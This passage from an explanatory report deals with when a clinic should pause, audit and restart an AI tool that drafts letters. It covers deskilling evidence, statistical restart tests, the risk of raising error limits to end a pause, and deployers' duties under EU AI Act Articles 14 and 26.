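The studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the first days of a pause are the riskiest. But writing a letter is very different from spotting a growth, and the evidence is limited even within medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves call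 that study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of work with and without it. The clinic's comparison arm can provide both if every clinician takes a turn. If one volunteer writes all the letters in that arm, the others get no practice, and the clinic measures only that person's speed. The clinic should use the latest times in its fallback plan, not the original 12 minutes.

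### Conditions for restarting

The clinic writes its restart conditions together with its stopping rule. After a pause for errors, it requires an identified cause, a fix that works on the failed cases, a period of full checking and a decision by a named person.

The cause of an error may lie outside the AI model. Three wrong doses could come from a model update, a speech recogniser that confuses two drug names, or a reviewer having to check 60 letters instead of 40, which a better model would not fix.

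After a false pause there may be no cause to find, so a clinic that had to find one before restarting might never restart. The clinic could instead audit another 200 randomly chosen letters from the AI arm and drop the first two conditions if no more than four contain a serious error. An AI arm with the accepted error rate of 1% would pass this audit 95% of the time, and one with a 5% rate would pass about 3% of the time.

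To test a fix, the clinic runs the failed cases again from the original recordings. AI drafts can vary between runs, so a single test has an 80% chance of missing a fault that appears in one run out of five. The clinic would need 14 clean runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. It should also test some ordinary cases, because a change that corrects the doses might introduce other errors.

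The AI arm then restarts at 20 letters a day for a week. After the reviewer approves each letter, a second person audits it before it goes out, so the clinic can correct any errors. The AI arm returns to full volume if no more than one of the 100 letters has a serious error. An arm with a 5% serious error rate would pass this test about 4% of the time, while an arm with a 1% rate would pass 74% of the time. A service that normally checks only a sample or flagged items should check every item during this period.

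The restart week takes more staff time than the pause. Each day, writing the other 100 letters takes 20 hours and the 20 AI letters take 5.4 hours including the audits, for a total of 25.4 hours. The fallback staff have to stay until the end of that week to cover this work.

The person who decides whether to restart should not be responsible for achieving the saving expected from the tool. They should record the evidence for each restart condition. They should also have a deadline, perhaps four weeks, to restart the AI arm, extend the pause for a stated reason or withdraw the tool. Otherwise, the pause can continue indefinitely without anyone having decided that it should.

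If the clinic paused because reviewers had too much to check, then before restarting it needs evidence that they will have enough time. For example, reviewers might check a trial batch in less than 5.5 minutes a letter, or the manager might add enough hours to the rota.

### Raising the limit to end a pause

The quickest way to end a pause is to raise the limit. If the clinic found three serious errors in 50 letters and then changed the limit to four, it could restart that afternoon without fixing anything, but its chance of catching a 5% error rate in a given week would fall from 46% to 24%. After the next bad week, someone could argue for raising the limit again, to five.

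Some limits need changing, because the comparison arm may show that handwritten letters exceed them just as often, or the definition of a serious error may include mistakes that could not affect a patient. The clinic should meet the existing conditions for restarting before it considers a new limit. Someone with no stake in the saving should then propose the new limit, using months of audits instead of the week that triggered the pause. The proposal should show how often the old and new limits would cause a false pause or miss a real fault.

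It helps to ask whether the clinic would have made the same change in a quiet month. The same kind of evidence should also be able to lower a limit, for instance if handwritten letters have far fewer serious errors than the clinic assumed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make some organisations suspend an AI system whatever their own rules say. These duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for sifting job applications and AI in some regulated products, including medical devices. A tool that only drafts letters is probably outside this class unless it counts as a medical device. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification, so adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the class (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026).

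Article 14 mainly covers how suppliers design a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier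 immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

"Reason to consider" seems to require much less than proof. Two serious errors with an obvious shared cause might require a hospital to suspend a high-risk tool, even if the hospital's own rule called for pausing at three. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help them find released items to recheck.

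Neither article limits how many cases an overseer may handle or sets a minimum time for each. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time, but the deployer has to decide how much. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, and those guidelines could be more specific.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without changing the wording of either article. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for regulated products whose own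 safety rules protect people at least as well.

### Weighing the harm of pausing against the harm of continuing

A pause prevents errors only if the fallback is more accurate than the AI arm would have been. Suppose handwritten letters have serious errors 2% of the time, the AI arm normally has them 1% of the time, and a fault would raise this to 5%. In a week of 600 letters, pausing a faulty tool prevents 18 serious errors, while pausing a sound one causes six. A pause therefore prevents more errors than it causes, on average, if the chance of a fault is above

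6 ÷ (6 + 18) = 25%

If handwritten letters are as accurate as AI-assisted letters normally are, pausing a tool that is working properly causes no extra errors, so the clinic can pause on a much weaker suspicion of a fault.

Delays can change whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose handwritten letters also have a 1% error rate and there is an even chance that the tool is faulty. A week's pause would then prevent 12 serious errors on average, but with 13 staff hours it would leave 275 letters waiting. If about 4% of those delays did as much harm as a serious error, they would cancel the benefit. This could easily happen if the clinic sent letters in order of arrival, but would be much less likely if it sent urgent letters first.

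Some patients lose more than others when a useful AI tool is paused. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before they had it, while the rate for experienced doctors did not rise. Moving the inexperienced doctors' patients to experienced colleagues during a pause would probably not help, because even without AI the inexperienced doctors found such polyps at least as often as their experienced colleagues.
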